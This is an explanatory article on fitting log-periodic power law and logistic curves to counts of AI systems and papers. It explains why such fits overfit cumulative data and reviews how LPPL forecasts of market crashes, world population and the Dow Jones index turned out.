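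The study also plots the number of papers that mention large language models, and a logistic curve fits the data with a higher R² than an exponential. This was almost inevitable, because a well-fitted logistic can always do at least as well as an exponential. The exponential is the limiting case of a logistic as its ceiling goes to infinity.

Later paper counts give the forecasts a harder test than the counts of systems do, because the curve for AI papers had almost stopped accelerating. It implies about 30,000 new papers in 2024 and 31,000 in both 2025 and 2026. Contaldi (2026) measured how much arXiv's main AI categories actually grew, comparing January to September of each year with the same months a year earlier:

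| Series | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted curve, all AI papers | +5% | −1% |
| Fitted curve, computation and language | −17% | −23% |
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | +41% | +43% |
| arXiv, machine learning | +20% | +25% |
| arXiv, computation and language | +21% | +19% |
| arXiv, all of computer science | +24% | +33% |

The rows for the fitted curve compare whole calendar years. For computation and language, the field that includes most work on language models, the curve's direction was wrong in both years. Its midpoint was in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

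Comparing growth rates partly avoids the problem of matching definitions. Contaldi's figures include papers cross-listed from other categories, so a paper on language models may appear in all three AI categories. The study's description of its dataset does not mention cross-lists. If authors had begun to list more of their papers under artificial intelligence, that category would have grown faster than the research itself. But *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted only papers whose primary category was in computer science, and these rose by 36.5% between January to October 2025 and the same months of 2026.

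The totals are harder to compare. According to *Article statistics for 2025*, arXiv received 136,823 computer-science papers that year, plus 15,395 cross-lists from other fields. That happens to be close to the study's running total for AI papers by the end of 2023. Not all computer science is AI, and the yearly number of AI papers can differ several-fold depending on the definition. But no reasonable definition turns growth of 20 to 40% into the flat line that the curve implies.

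The number of papers can rise faster than the amount of research, since AI systems now help to write them. Contaldi found a sharp break in arXiv submissions between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of models that could carry out long tasks by themselves. The break was strongest in mathematics, where monthly submissions doubled in a year. But the categories for artificial intelligence and for computation and language showed no break, so a sudden increase in machine-written papers cannot easily explain why the forecasts for AI failed.

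There is a little evidence that growth is slowing. On Contaldi's fitted trend, papers on computation and language grew by 44% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, but they grew by only about 20% in each of the last two years. The number of new papers would have to fall, not just grow more slowly, to match the study's curve.

The number of peer-reviewed papers also rose steeply. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 2,445 accepted papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, with the strongest growth from 2023 on.

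Counts from October 2026 on will need more care, because arXiv now limits each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi saw no reduction in the first three weeks. The October total had reached 31,672 by the 23rd, compared with 27,692 for all of October 2025.

### From a count to the singularity

Jin and colleagues use their forecasts to argue that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They use the term to mean the point at which AI surpasses humans in every area and its development accelerates without limit. They reason that no singularity is near because the count follows logistic waves and the present wave will level off by 2040.

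Any sum of logistic curves must level off, whatever the data, so a good fit cannot show that AI growth will level off. The LPPL instead assumes that growth speeds up towards a critical time. The two formulas were practically tied on the total series, despite their opposite forecasts. If the LPPL had come first by 0.33, that would have been no better evidence that a singularity was coming.

A count of systems is also a poor measure of AI progress, because a modest advance on a single benchmark adds as much to it as a model that a billion people use. The number of entries fell after 2023, but Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. The computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The count can fall while models improve rapidly if companies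 put more of their resources into fewer and larger models.

A count of notable AI systems does not measure how much each one speeds up research, which is the kind of feedback that arguments for a singularity rely on. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data, did the statistical analysis, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in about three and three-quarter hours, with some 60 interventions from Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Chen and colleagues write that automated research systems already propose hypotheses and run experiments, although in evaluations their output still has missing analyses and poorly supported conclusions.

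Jin and colleagues offer two further reasons to expect a slowdown. They fitted logistic curves to the number of internet users, as a proxy for training data, and to the average number of transistors in new graphics chips, as a proxy for computing power. Both curves approach their ceilings after 2035. But the number of internet users is limited by the population, and users can keep producing text and video after everyone is online. The transistor count leaves out how many chips the industry makes. The AI Index estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022.

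None of this establishes that a singularity is close. Growth of 4.4 times a year is very fast, but it is exponential, so it has no critical time. Forecasting capability requires a measure of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes one, an index that combines at least four benchmark scores for each model. Fitting curves to such measures raises its own problems.

### A hyperbola fitted to five measures

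A year after the study, a half-joking blog post reached the opposite conclusion with a simpler curve. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted a hyperbola to five measures of AI progress:

x(t) = k/(tc − t) + c

The curve is the LPPL without its log-periodic oscillation and with the exponent fixed at −1. The five measures were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the interval between major releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of arXiv papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months.

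The method resembles the modern way of fitting an LPPL. For each possible tc, a linear regression finds the best k and c. Pedersen first looked for the date with the lowest total error across all five measures, but the best date was always infinitely far away. A hyperbola with a distant singularity is nearly a straight line, and a straight line fits noisy data well enough. Any date the program returned was therefore the edge of its search range.

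Pedersen then examined each measure separately and accepted a date only if R² rose to a peak there and fell on either side. Only the count of "emergent" papers had such a peak, in 2034. Removing that series sent the date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other did not change it. Copilot's share of code had only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable numbers fits them exactly. A reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them did not change the date.

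The post interprets the result as a singularity in human attention, since the measures of the machines themselves were closer to straight lines. The test doesn't establish even that, because a peak in R² shows only that a series curves upwards, as an ordinary exponential also does. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, with values of 1, 4 and 16 in years 0, 2 and 4. A hyperbola with k = 26.7, c = −4 and tc = 5.33 passes through all three points. It puts a singularity sixteen months after the last point, even though a quantity that doubles every year never becomes infinite in finite time.

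Pedersen's date shows only that papers about emergence were multiplying faster than a straight line, which might equally be because the word had become fashionable. The post concedes that the curve may bend into a logistic if the hype fades. Jin and colleagues had fitted a logistic to counts of AI papers from the same archive and projected that the wave would be over by 2036. Because a logistic always levels off and Pedersen's curve always goes to infinity, each fit could only estimate when that would happen.

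## Why does the curve match cumulative counts so well, and when is that overfitting?

The LPPL matches cumulative counts closely mainly because running totals are so smooth that many curves fit them well. The LPPL also has enough parameters to follow a few slow bends, and adding up random variation can create bends that look log-periodic. The model is overfitted when its oscillations reproduce chance bends, or the dates of one-off events, rather than a pattern that will continue.

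### Why running totals give a high R²

Suppose that ten new systems appear in an average year, at random and with no trend, for 60 years. A straight line fitted to the yearly counts explains almost none of their variation, with a typical R² of about 0.02. A straight line fitted to the running total of the same counts typically has an R² of about 0.999, because the residuals are tiny compared with the spread of a total that climbs from 10 to 600.

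A curve can have a high R² and still have large errors. Jin and colleagues fitted a plain logistic curve to the total number of AI systems and got an R² of 0.985, yet the curve was off by 50% on average. The errors were probably mostly in the early decades, when the totals were too small to affect R² much.

The usual least-squares scores also assume that errors at different dates are independent, but the errors in a running total are not. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured the effect in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels, then fitted the same model to the weekly cases and to the running totals. Both gave estimates of how fast the disease spread that were about right on average. But with running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about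 25% of the time, and the fits greatly underestimated the noise in the data.

Published models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic show the same false precision. According to the review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, the typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts than in those that used weekly or similar counts. King and colleagues recommend never fitting models to cumulative counts.

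For AI systems, the LPPL's typical error was 3.7 systems. If systems appear independently of one another, chance alone would typically put the cumulative count about 11 systems away from its underlying trend, and about 28 away by 2023. A small error therefore doesn't show that the curve is close to the trend, because the data and the curve may have drifted away from it together.

AIC also assumes independent errors, but the errors in cumulative totals are correlated, so it exaggerates the gaps between curves. On the total series, the LPPL's AIC was 202 lower than the plain logistic's. If the 60 totals contain only as much information as 20 independent observations, that difference shrinks to about 61. That is still large, so the count probably has bends that a single logistic misses, but they aren't necessarily log-periodic.

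### How an LPPL imitates successive waves

If a series has only two or three bends, the LPPL's three ripple parameters (ω, φ and C) can reproduce much of the shape that separate waves would give it.

The example from earlier sections, with A = 1,000, B = −100, m = 0.5, C = 0.06, ω = 8 and tc = 2040, shows how similar the two can look. Its bends form a staircase, and a sum of logistic curves can reproduce the steps. One sum that works has a starting level of 35 and these three waves:

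| Wave | Ceiling | Midpoint | Width parameter w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 150 | 1953 | 4.1 years |
| Second | 271 | mid-1994 | 4.2 years |
| Third | 180 | mid-2019 | 1.95 years |

The two curves give these totals:

| Year | LPPL | Three logistic waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 85 | 84 |
| 1960 | 159 | 162 |
| 1970 | 187 | 183 |
| 1980 | 194 | 193 |
| 1990 | 258 | 255 |
| 2000 | 396 | 400 |
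| 2010 | 453 | 451 |
| 2020 | 555 | 557 |
| 2023 | 612 | 610 |
| 2030 | 672 | 635 |
| 2035 | 763 | 636 |
| 2040 | 1,000 | 636 |

At five-year intervals from 1950 to 2020, the curves never differ by more than about six systems. Treating one curve as the data and the other as the fit gives an R² of 0.9995, the same as the LPPL gets on the real count. Even in 2025 the curves are only about three systems apart. By 2040, one has reached a singularity and the other stopped growing about ten years earlier.

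The gap appears late because each curve's future depends on a part of its formula that past data barely constrain. The sum of logistic waves levels off because it has no fourth wave, while the LPPL keeps rising because its formula includes further ripples, each shorter than the last. Data up to 2023 cannot show whether the next ripple will occur.

Fitting the real AI count takes fewer bends than fitting this example. In the multi-logistic fit to the total, the first two waves account for only about 78 of the 771 systems in 2023. To reach a high R², the LPPL mainly has to follow the steep rise after 2010 and the slight easing as growth nears its fastest point in 2024, and a single ripple can produce both. Missing the early waves has little effect, since an error of seven systems at a quarter of the data points would lower R² by only about 0.0004.

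The other curves were not flexible enough to show whether the ripple was needed. The published scores for the polynomial are consistent only if it had three parameters, which makes it a quadratic. A quadratic or an exponential cannot switch between speeding up and slowing down, and a logistic can switch only once. The LPPL's better fit shows that the count has bends, but any curve with enough bends might have fit as well.

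However, the LPPL cannot follow waves that get further apart, which probably explains why it fits the academic series less well. A good LPPL fit is therefore some evidence that the gaps between bends do not clearly contradict a shortening pattern. With only two or three bends, many histories meet that condition by chance.

### Why adding up noise creates ripples

Some bends in a running total may come from chance alone. A gambler who bets on coin tosses wins and loses in no particular order, but the running balance drifts up and down in long swings. *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (Huang, Johansen and colleagues, 1999) showed that such swings can look log-periodic.

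The logarithm comes from the timing of the events. If events arrive at a rate proportional to 1/(tc − t), each halving of the time left before tc brings the same number of events, whether it takes 40 years or 5. The events are therefore evenly spread in ln(tc − t). LPPL ripples have equal lengths on that same scale, so a regular swing on it has the same timing as an LPPL ripple.

The length of the swings follows from a short calculation. Let the data run from t₁ to t₂, and write u for the distance they cover on the logarithmic scale:

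u = ln[(tc − t₁)/(tc − t₂)]

Random noise is a mixture of waves of every frequency, all equally strong on average. Adding up a wave of log-frequency ω across the whole range gives a total whose squared size is

(2/ω²)[1 − cos(ωu)]

The factor 1/ω² makes slow waves dominate, because halving the frequency quadruples the squared size. But a very slow wave does not complete even one cycle within the data, so it looks like part of the trend. Apart from the value at ω = 0, which is no wave at all, the expression is largest at the first positive solution of

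tan(ωu/2) = ωu/2

That solution is ωu/2 ≈ 4.49, which Huang and colleagues round to 3π/2, or 4.71. Then ωu is about 3π, and since each cycle takes 2π, about 1.5 ripples fit across the data. The log-frequency that noise favours is therefore

ω ≈ 3π/ln[(tc − t₁)/(tc − t₂)]

It depends only on the dates of the data and on tc, and not on anything about the system.

Huang and colleagues tested 1,000 artificial sequences of 100 events, none of which contained a real ripple. A standard test for oscillations found one in 99.4% of them, at better than 99% significance. The test assumes that the noise at different dates is independent, which is false for a running total. The spurious ripples shrank as the number of events grew, roughly halving when the number quadrupled.

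Collecting data unevenly can have a similar effect. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, researchers measured the chemistry of local groundwater from bottles of mineral water with known production dates. Shops had sold most of the older bottles, so the measurements became denser towards the earthquake, roughly as if they were evenly spaced in ln(tc − t). A later analysis, however, rejected noise as the explanation for the ripples in these data.

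Huang and colleagues ran a larger test on real data, using 27 aftershock sequences from southern California between 1933 and 1988. Aftershock rates fall roughly in proportion to 1/t after the main earthquake, which is the mirror image of growth towards a critical time. The team compared each sequence with artificial ones that had the same parameters but no built-in ripple. The running totals showed clear ripples in both the real and the artificial sequences.

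The log-frequency was within the range most likely for noise in 17 of the 27 sequences, higher in seven and lower in three. None of the six sequences with unusually strong oscillations was among the seven with a high log-frequency. The strongest oscillations were in the sequence that followed an earthquake near Santa Barbara Island, but four of the first ten artificial series had better ones. A second method, which did not use running totals, showed some hints of a real signal. The researchers thought settling the question would take ten times as many events.

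An accelerating running total gave a similar result. Huang and colleagues had already questioned the ripples in the data leading up to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. A further test used 1,000 artificial earthquake sequences with realistic dates and magnitudes but no built-in ripple. The LPPL fitted about a quarter of them more closely than it fitted the real data. Across the artificial sequences, the most common estimate of tc was about 1990.5, and most estimates were between 1988 and 1995. The fit to the real data gave 1989.9, which seemed accurate but could therefore have come from noise. In accelerating data, the fitted tc often falls soon after the last data point.

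Noise can also produce slow ripples without being summed, if each value tends to resemble the one before. Zhou and Sornette found in *Statistical Significance of Periodicity and Log-Periodicity with Heavy-Tailed Correlated Noise* that false alarms became much more common as this persistence increased. One of their most persistent series had about two apparent cycles in 100 points. Correlation between successive values may also explain some ripples in share prices. Hosseinzadeh compared the log-periodic signal in the Tehran index with artificial noise and found that such correlation remained a plausible source of the signal in the 2019–2020 bubble.

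The computed uncertainty of a fit does not reveal this problem. In a test, Gross and Rundle found that a standard least-squares program understated the true errors, and that its error estimates were less accurate for the log-periodic curve than for a plain power law (abstract in *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus*, 2018).

### How many ripples would the AI counts contain?

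For data from 1950 to 2023 and tc = 2040, u = ln(90/17) ≈ 1.67. Noise alone would then most likely produce a log-frequency of about 5.7, just below 6, the usual lower limit for a believable fit. At ω = 8, the data would contain 2.1 ripples, not many more than the 1.5 expected from noise.

Since the tc of the actual AI fit is unpublished, the table shows how the result would change with tc:

| Critical time | ω favoured by noise | Ripples in the data if ω = 8 | ω needed for 2.5 ripples |
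| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 2040 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 2050 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| 2060 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 14.4 |

The later the critical time, the fewer ripples the data can contain. Zhou and Sornette, in *Generalized q-Analysis of Log-Periodicity*, discard any fit whose ω is no higher than the value that noise favours. For a given ω, this rule sets a latest acceptable date:

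tc < t₂ + (t₂ − t₁)/(exp(3π/ω) − 1)

With ω = 8 and the AI dates, the limit is about 2055. A stricter version, which requires ω to be a third higher than the noise value, moves the limit to 2042. A fit with a later date might still be right, but its ripples would not be evidence for it.

The last column of the table applies a common filter for share prices, which requires at least 2.5 ripples. Huang and colleagues found that noise had around a 10% chance of producing that many, so passing the filter does not prove that a ripple is real. *A case study of speculative financial bubbles*, on South African shares, treats three ripples as generally enough. With tc = 2040, three ripples would require an ω of at least 11.3, near the top of the usual range.

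Papers print the formula for counting ripples in different ways. The South African study and *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) both use

number of ripples = (ω/2π) ln[(tc − t₁)/(tc − t₂)]

The ripple count should use ω/2π, since a full cycle takes 2π. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (Shu, Song and Zhu, 2021) gives ω/2 in its list of filters and ω/π in the explanation below it, both with a threshold of 2.5. The version with ω/π counts half-ripples, so the 1.5 ripples typical of noise count as 3 and pass the filter. An AI fit with ω = 8 and tc = 2040 would score 4.2 instead of 2.1.

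The Bitcoin study applies the filter only when the ripple is at least 5% of the power-law term. This threshold is poorly suited to cumulative counts. For a curve that never falls, with m = 0.5 and ω of 10 or more, the ripple is always smaller than 5% of that term, so the filter would never apply.

### How a running total can hide a real ripple

Adding up data can also destroy a real log-periodic signal. Johansen, Sornette and Hansen, in *Punctuated vortex coalescence and discrete scale invariance in two-dimensional turbulence*, generated ten series of 30 points from the formula

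y(t) = t^(−0.5)[1 + 0.1 cos(7 ln t)]

The data here contain a real ripple of 10%. The gaps between the dates were random, from 0 to 20 units of ordinary time, so the points were not evenly spread in ln t. In the original values, the standard test found the ripple at the right frequency, with better than 99.5% significance. When the researchers added the values up and repeated the test, it no longer found the ripple.

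The LPPL formula explains why. A running total averages the fast and slow stretches of each cycle, which shrinks the ripple by the factor

m/√(m² + ω²)

For this series, m is 0.5 in the running total and ω is 7, so the factor is about 1/14. The 10% ripple in the original values becomes a 0.7% ripple in the running total.

An LPPL with m = 0.5 and ω = 8 has a factor of 1/16. If AI laboratories really did work in log-periodic cycles, and the number of new systems per year varied by 10% around its trend, the ripple in the running total would be only about 0.6% of the power-law term. In the earlier example, that is about three systems in 2010, when the total was around 450. Chance alone could easily move that total by 20.

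The same factor helps the forecaster when the ripple is large. A 3% ripple in the total requires the yearly number of new systems to swing by almost 50% around its trend. With about 90 new systems a year, chance variation is only around 10%, so a swing that large should be visible in the recent yearly counts. If it isn't, the ripple is probably an artifact of the fit.

A signal is sometimes stronger in a running total than in the data being summed. In their study of pressure tanks, Zhou and Sornette measured the ripple in the energy released at each pressure and in the running total for five tanks. The ripple was much stronger in the running total for two tanks, about equally strong for two others, and weaker for the fifth. They explain that summing the data removes noise but also shrinks the ripple, so the result depends on which effect is larger. However, their main significance levels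 assume independent noise. Huang and colleagues had argued in their Loma Prieta study that summed noise is the better comparison for a running total, and by that comparison the strong results would be less impressive.

Even careful frequency analysis may not separate the signal from the noise. According to *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain* (2010), the frequencies in an LPPL curve can overlap almost completely with those in summed random noise. The curve is easier to distinguish near the critical time, when its oscillations are faster, and against noise that, unlike the errors in a cumulative count, keeps returning to an average.

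### Which case do yearly counts resemble?

Yearly counts of AI systems resemble both sets of experiments. The data come at even calendar intervals and are then added up, like the series in which the ripple disappeared. But the random variation comes from individual systems that appear more and more often, like the earthquakes before Loma Prieta. A running total of AI systems could therefore both lose a real ripple and gain a false one.

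The AI systems are also bunched more tightly than the basic formula for noise assumes. On the multi-logistic curve, about half of all the systems up to 2023 appeared after the start of 2018. With tc = 2040, those five years cover only about 15% of the logarithmic scale, so an even spread would have put about 15% of the systems there. Huang and colleagues found in simulations of aftershocks that bunching raises the log-frequency that noise tends to produce, because most events fall within a shorter range. For AI systems, noise might therefore tend to produce a value above 5.7, which would make a fit with ω = 8 even less convincing.

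This calculation does not show that the bends in the AI count are noise. The history of the field offers real causes for them, and the early waves are far too distinct to be purely accidental. But if those causes are separate breakthroughs, the LPPL is still overfitting when it derives a scaling ratio and a critical time from their dates. The curve would describe the past accurately but would not help predict when the next breakthrough will come.

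A poor LPPL fit to a cumulative count would also be weak evidence, because the running total could have averaged away a log-periodic rhythm in the underlying activity. The near-perfect R² on the AI total is therefore compatible with either a real log-periodic ripple or a few unrelated waves, with some chance variation on top.

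## How have its forecasts turned out?

In financial markets, some LPPL forecasts made in advance have come true, though most covered only weeks or months and the forecasters judged the results themselves. The long-range forecasts of world population and share prices, which are closer to technology forecasts, were far too high.

A curve fitted after a crash is much weaker evidence than a forecast made before it. Someone who knows when the crash came can choose, perhaps without noticing, where the data start and end and which of several similar fits to report.

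### Crashes fitted in hindsight

Brée and Joseph checked fits of this kind on the Hang Seng index of Hong Kong shares from 1970 to 2008. They found eleven crashes, defining a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 trading days of the index reaching its highest point in about a year. They fitted the LPPL to the run-up to each crash and checked whether m and ω were within the ranges that supporters of the model had reported before earlier crashes (0.15 to 0.51 for m and 4.8 to 7.9 for ω). Both parameters were within these ranges for seven of the eleven crashes.

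The studies behind these ranges had already included eight of the crashes, so only the other three (1981, 2000 and 2007) tested the ranges. The best fit for 1981 had m = 2.41 and ω = 3.0, and the best fit for 2000 had m = 1.00 and ω = 18.4, so both fits failed. The fit for 2007 passed and put tc one day after the last data point. But the data ended at the peak, which nobody could have identified at the time, and one day ahead was the earliest date that counted as a prediction.

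The 2000 crash also shows how easily a failed forecast can be made to look successful in hindsight. A second fit had acceptable parameters and put the crash nine days ahead, and its error was only 5% larger than the best fit's. A researcher looking for confirmation could have reported the second fit instead.

Every run-up in this test ended in a crash, so the test cannot measure false alarms. An earlier test by Graf v. Bothmer and Meister, summarised by Brée and Joseph, measured misses on a larger scale. It used three-year windows of the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000, and required that the fitted curve never fall and that ω be between 7 and 13. Of the 229 windows that came within a year of a crash, only 65 produced a warning.

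Sornette and Johansen counted false alarms on the Hang Seng index. They moved a window of about 18 months through the data from 1980 to 1999, one week at a time. An alarm required a cluster of neighbouring fits with suitable parameters and a critical time within about ten weeks. Of the nine alarms, five preceded declines of roughly 30 to 50%, two preceded declines of 15 and 20%, and two were false. The method clearly missed one decline, of about 25% in 1990.

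Sornette and Johansen then calculated how likely this result was by chance. They divided the twenty years into 120 two-month periods, six of which contained a crash. Nine alarms placed at random would hit five of the six with a probability of about 4 in a million. However, they ran the test after the crashes, with parameter ranges drawn partly from Hong Kong's own crashes, which makes the result less impressive than if they had set the rules beforehand. The result is also weak evidence about timing. They note that an alarm does not depend on a correct tc, and the 1981 alarm began about three weeks after the peak that Brée and Joseph identify.

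### Feigenbaum's objections

In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum tested the daily changes in the S&P 500 index from 1980 to 1987. Sornette and Johansen quote the main results in their reply. The ripple was statistically significant at the 95% level when the data ran up to the crash of October 1987. With the last year of data removed, it was no longer significant, and the best fit put the crash in June 1986, sixteen months too early. Even in the full data, the accelerating trend had about a 30% probability of arising by chance.

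Sornette and Johansen reply that nobody can reliably analyse a critical point after removing the 15% of the data closest to it. They say they would have rejected the 1986 date anyway, because another parameter in the fit had the meaningless value of 1,285 years. They attribute the weak trend to noise.

The argument about critical points is reasonable, but it means that forecasters may lack the most informative data. Someone making a forecast in 1986 could not have known that the most informative year was still to come. For a series that starts in 1950 and has a critical time of 2040, the last 15% begins in mid-2026, so data that end in 2023 would include none of it.

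The two sides also disagreed about how often the pattern appears by chance. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette had fitted the model to 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow. Eleven of the fits were about as good as those for the run-ups to the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and six of those eleven also had suitable parameters. All six came from the periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. They also fitted the model to 1,000 artificial series with changing volatility like that of share prices, and only two met both criteria.

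Feigenbaum correctly objected that each set of artificial series rules out only one possible source of false patterns. But the result for 1962 is some of the better hindsight evidence for the model, because the researchers did not know about that slow crash until they found it through their fits.

### Sealed forecasts

In November 2009 the Financial Crisis Observatory, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, began a much better test, the Financial Bubble Experiment. The group scanned thousands of price series every week and wrote down its most confident forecasts. At first it published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. About six months later it released the documents, and anyone could check them against the fingerprints, so the group could not revise a forecast or hide a failure.

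Most forecasts gave two windows for the end of a bubble, a narrow one with a probability of 60% and a wide one with a probability of 90%. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, report the first four results:

| Asset | 60% window | What happened | The group's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stalled within the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wide window closed | Success |
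| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began within the window | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year, one to two months before the forecast | The bubble had already ended |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

The Brazilian forecast succeeded only if a plateau counts as the end of a bubble. The group still classed cotton as a bubble in November 2010, eight months after the forecast window had closed.

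A second round followed in May 2010. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) names seven bubbles and gives forecast windows for palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq share index and an American property index, but it doesn't give scores for the forecasts.

The third round was the largest. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and gave time windows for 25 of them. They later scored each forecast as −1, 0 or 1, a method they call "somewhat subjective". Of the 23 windows scored for timing, 15 were successes, five were neutral and three were failures. Including the first round, 17 of 27 scored forecasts were successes, or 63%.

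However, the 15 successes were not independent, because many of the markets fell together. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data, so one good or lucky call could have produced most of the successes. For 23 of the assets, the wide window opened on or before 10 November, so the group was mostly forecasting that the bubbles were ending at that moment. Taiwan's share index fell with the others, but its window did not open until 13 November, and it received the lowest score. F5 Networks, an American technology company, was a clearer success because it was not part of the general correction and its window did not open until 2 December.

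Nobody knows how many successes chance would have produced, because the group did not define success precisely in advance or score a comparison set of randomly chosen assets. A bubble can count as over when the price only levels off, so many rising prices would probably have received a neutral score or better within six months.

Yan and colleagues present two other forecasts from the same group as successes. One was for the oil price, which peaked on 3 July 2008, within the group's 80% range of 17 May to 14 July. The group calculated that range after the crash, but from data available when it made its original forecast in June.

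The other forecast, for the Shanghai share index, went online on 10 July 2009. It gave a 60% chance that the bubble would end between 17 and 27 July, and an 80% chance that it would end between 10 July and 10 August. The index dropped sharply on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August and then lost 22% over the month. Only the wider window contained the peak. An unpublished update five days after the forecast gave an 80% range that ended on 3 August, one day before the peak.

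Yan and colleagues chose these cases because they were successes, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts succeed. Brée and Joseph cite an earlier critique by Laloux and colleagues that described two crash forecasts published in advance, one of which came true.

A different test by Yan and colleagues did use separate data for fitting and checking. They tried to predict rebounds, where a long fall in prices ends, by fitting an upside-down LPPL to thousands of windows of the S&P 500. They used data from before 1975 to find which features of the fits tended to precede a rebound, then applied those rules to the years from 1975 to 2009. The alarms predicted far more rebounds than random alarms covering the same amount of time would have. This suggests that LPPL fits contain some information about turning points in prices. But the researchers knew the whole price history when they designed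 the method, and the alarms combined many features of many fits rather than relying on one critical time.

### Recent studies and AI shares

More recent studies have often gone back to analyzing bubbles in hindsight. In December 2025, Hosseinzadeh published a study of the Tehran market's 2020 and 2023 bubbles. He writes that earlier research has shown the model to have predictive power "when carefully calibrated". Forecasters could use that condition to excuse almost any failure, unless they say beforehand what careful calibration involves.

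*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* notes that the newer versions of the model that add measures of hype use LPPL fits to label past periods as bubbles. Any agreement between these versions and the LPPL is therefore not independent confirmation.

For AI shares, *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) uses a different method, a statistical test for explosive price growth. It dates a bubble in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024. It also finds bubbles in the chipmakers TSMC and Micron that began in autumn 2025 and were still under way when the study appeared, but none in the Nasdaq index. The test identifies when a bubble started or stopped but does not forecast when one will end. Nvidia's shares later rose well above their 2024 level, so the end of its bubble was not a lasting collapse. A sealed LPPL forecast for one of these companies would test the model better than another fit to an old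 crash.

### World population and the Dow Jones index

The closest precedent for forecasting a technology with the LPPL is a 2001 study by Johansen and Sornette. They concluded that world population and the world economy were both heading for a critical time in 2052, give or take 10 years.

To get that margin, they refitted the population curve after adding or removing data points. Dropping the earliest points, so that the series began in 1000, 1250 or 1500 instead of year 0, made little difference, with critical times from 2053 to 2059. Changing the end of the series mattered more:

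| Last data point | Critical time | ω | Years left until tc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 2034 | 4.9 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 5.5 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 5.8 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 6.3 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 6.5 | 62 |

Johansen and Sornette left out the fit to data ending in 1970 because it disagreed with the others. The remaining seven fits put the critical time between 2043 and 2062, which gives 2052 ± 10. The ±10 is only the spread of seven overlapping fits, and it excludes a second solution for the full data that put the critical time at 2079.

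As the data advanced by 30 years, the critical time moved 28 years later, so the singularity stayed about 60 years away, as the last column of the table shows. This should have been a warning, because a genuine critical date should stay roughly where it is as new data arrive. An even older forecast fits the same pattern. In their 1960 paper *Doomsday: Friday 13 November A.D. 2026*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a power law without ripples and got a date 66 years ahead.

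With its published parameters, Johansen and Sornette's curve gives a world population of roughly 13.7 billion for 2026, compared with the United Nations figure of about 8.3 billion. Those parameters are rounded and give only 5.2 billion for 1998, about 0.7 billion too low, so the exact curve was probably even further above the real figure for 2026. Linear extrapolation would have been far more accurate. The population had grown from five to six billion in the twelve years to 1999, and another billion every twelve years would have brought it to about 8.2 billion in 2026.

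For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette used a formula with two extra parameters, which let the log-frequency change over time. They fitted it to about 2,500 monthly values from 1790 to late 1999 and got a critical time of 2053, close to the 2056 for population. They considered this agreement remarkable, but two other solutions for the Dow, with errors at most 0.3% larger, gave 2046 and 2067.

Two more solutions passed their filters with errors about 16% larger, giving dates of 2007 and 2009. The Dow did peak in 2007, and it lost more than half its value by early 2009. Johansen and Sornette had not chosen 2007 as their forecast, though, and with five candidate dates spread over sixty years, one was quite likely to fall near a major crash.

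Their other economic series add little support for the date. For world output and the regional share indices, they fixed the critical time at 2040, 2050 or 2060 and checked that a power law then fitted reasonably well. When they instead estimated the critical time by fitting a plain power law, they got 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P 500.

The Dow curve also forecast specific levels, rising from about 11,000 at the start of 2000 to 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The actual index never closed above 31,000 in 2018–2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000, less than half the forecast for that year. The index has grown about 6% a year since 2000, compared with about 9% on the curve.

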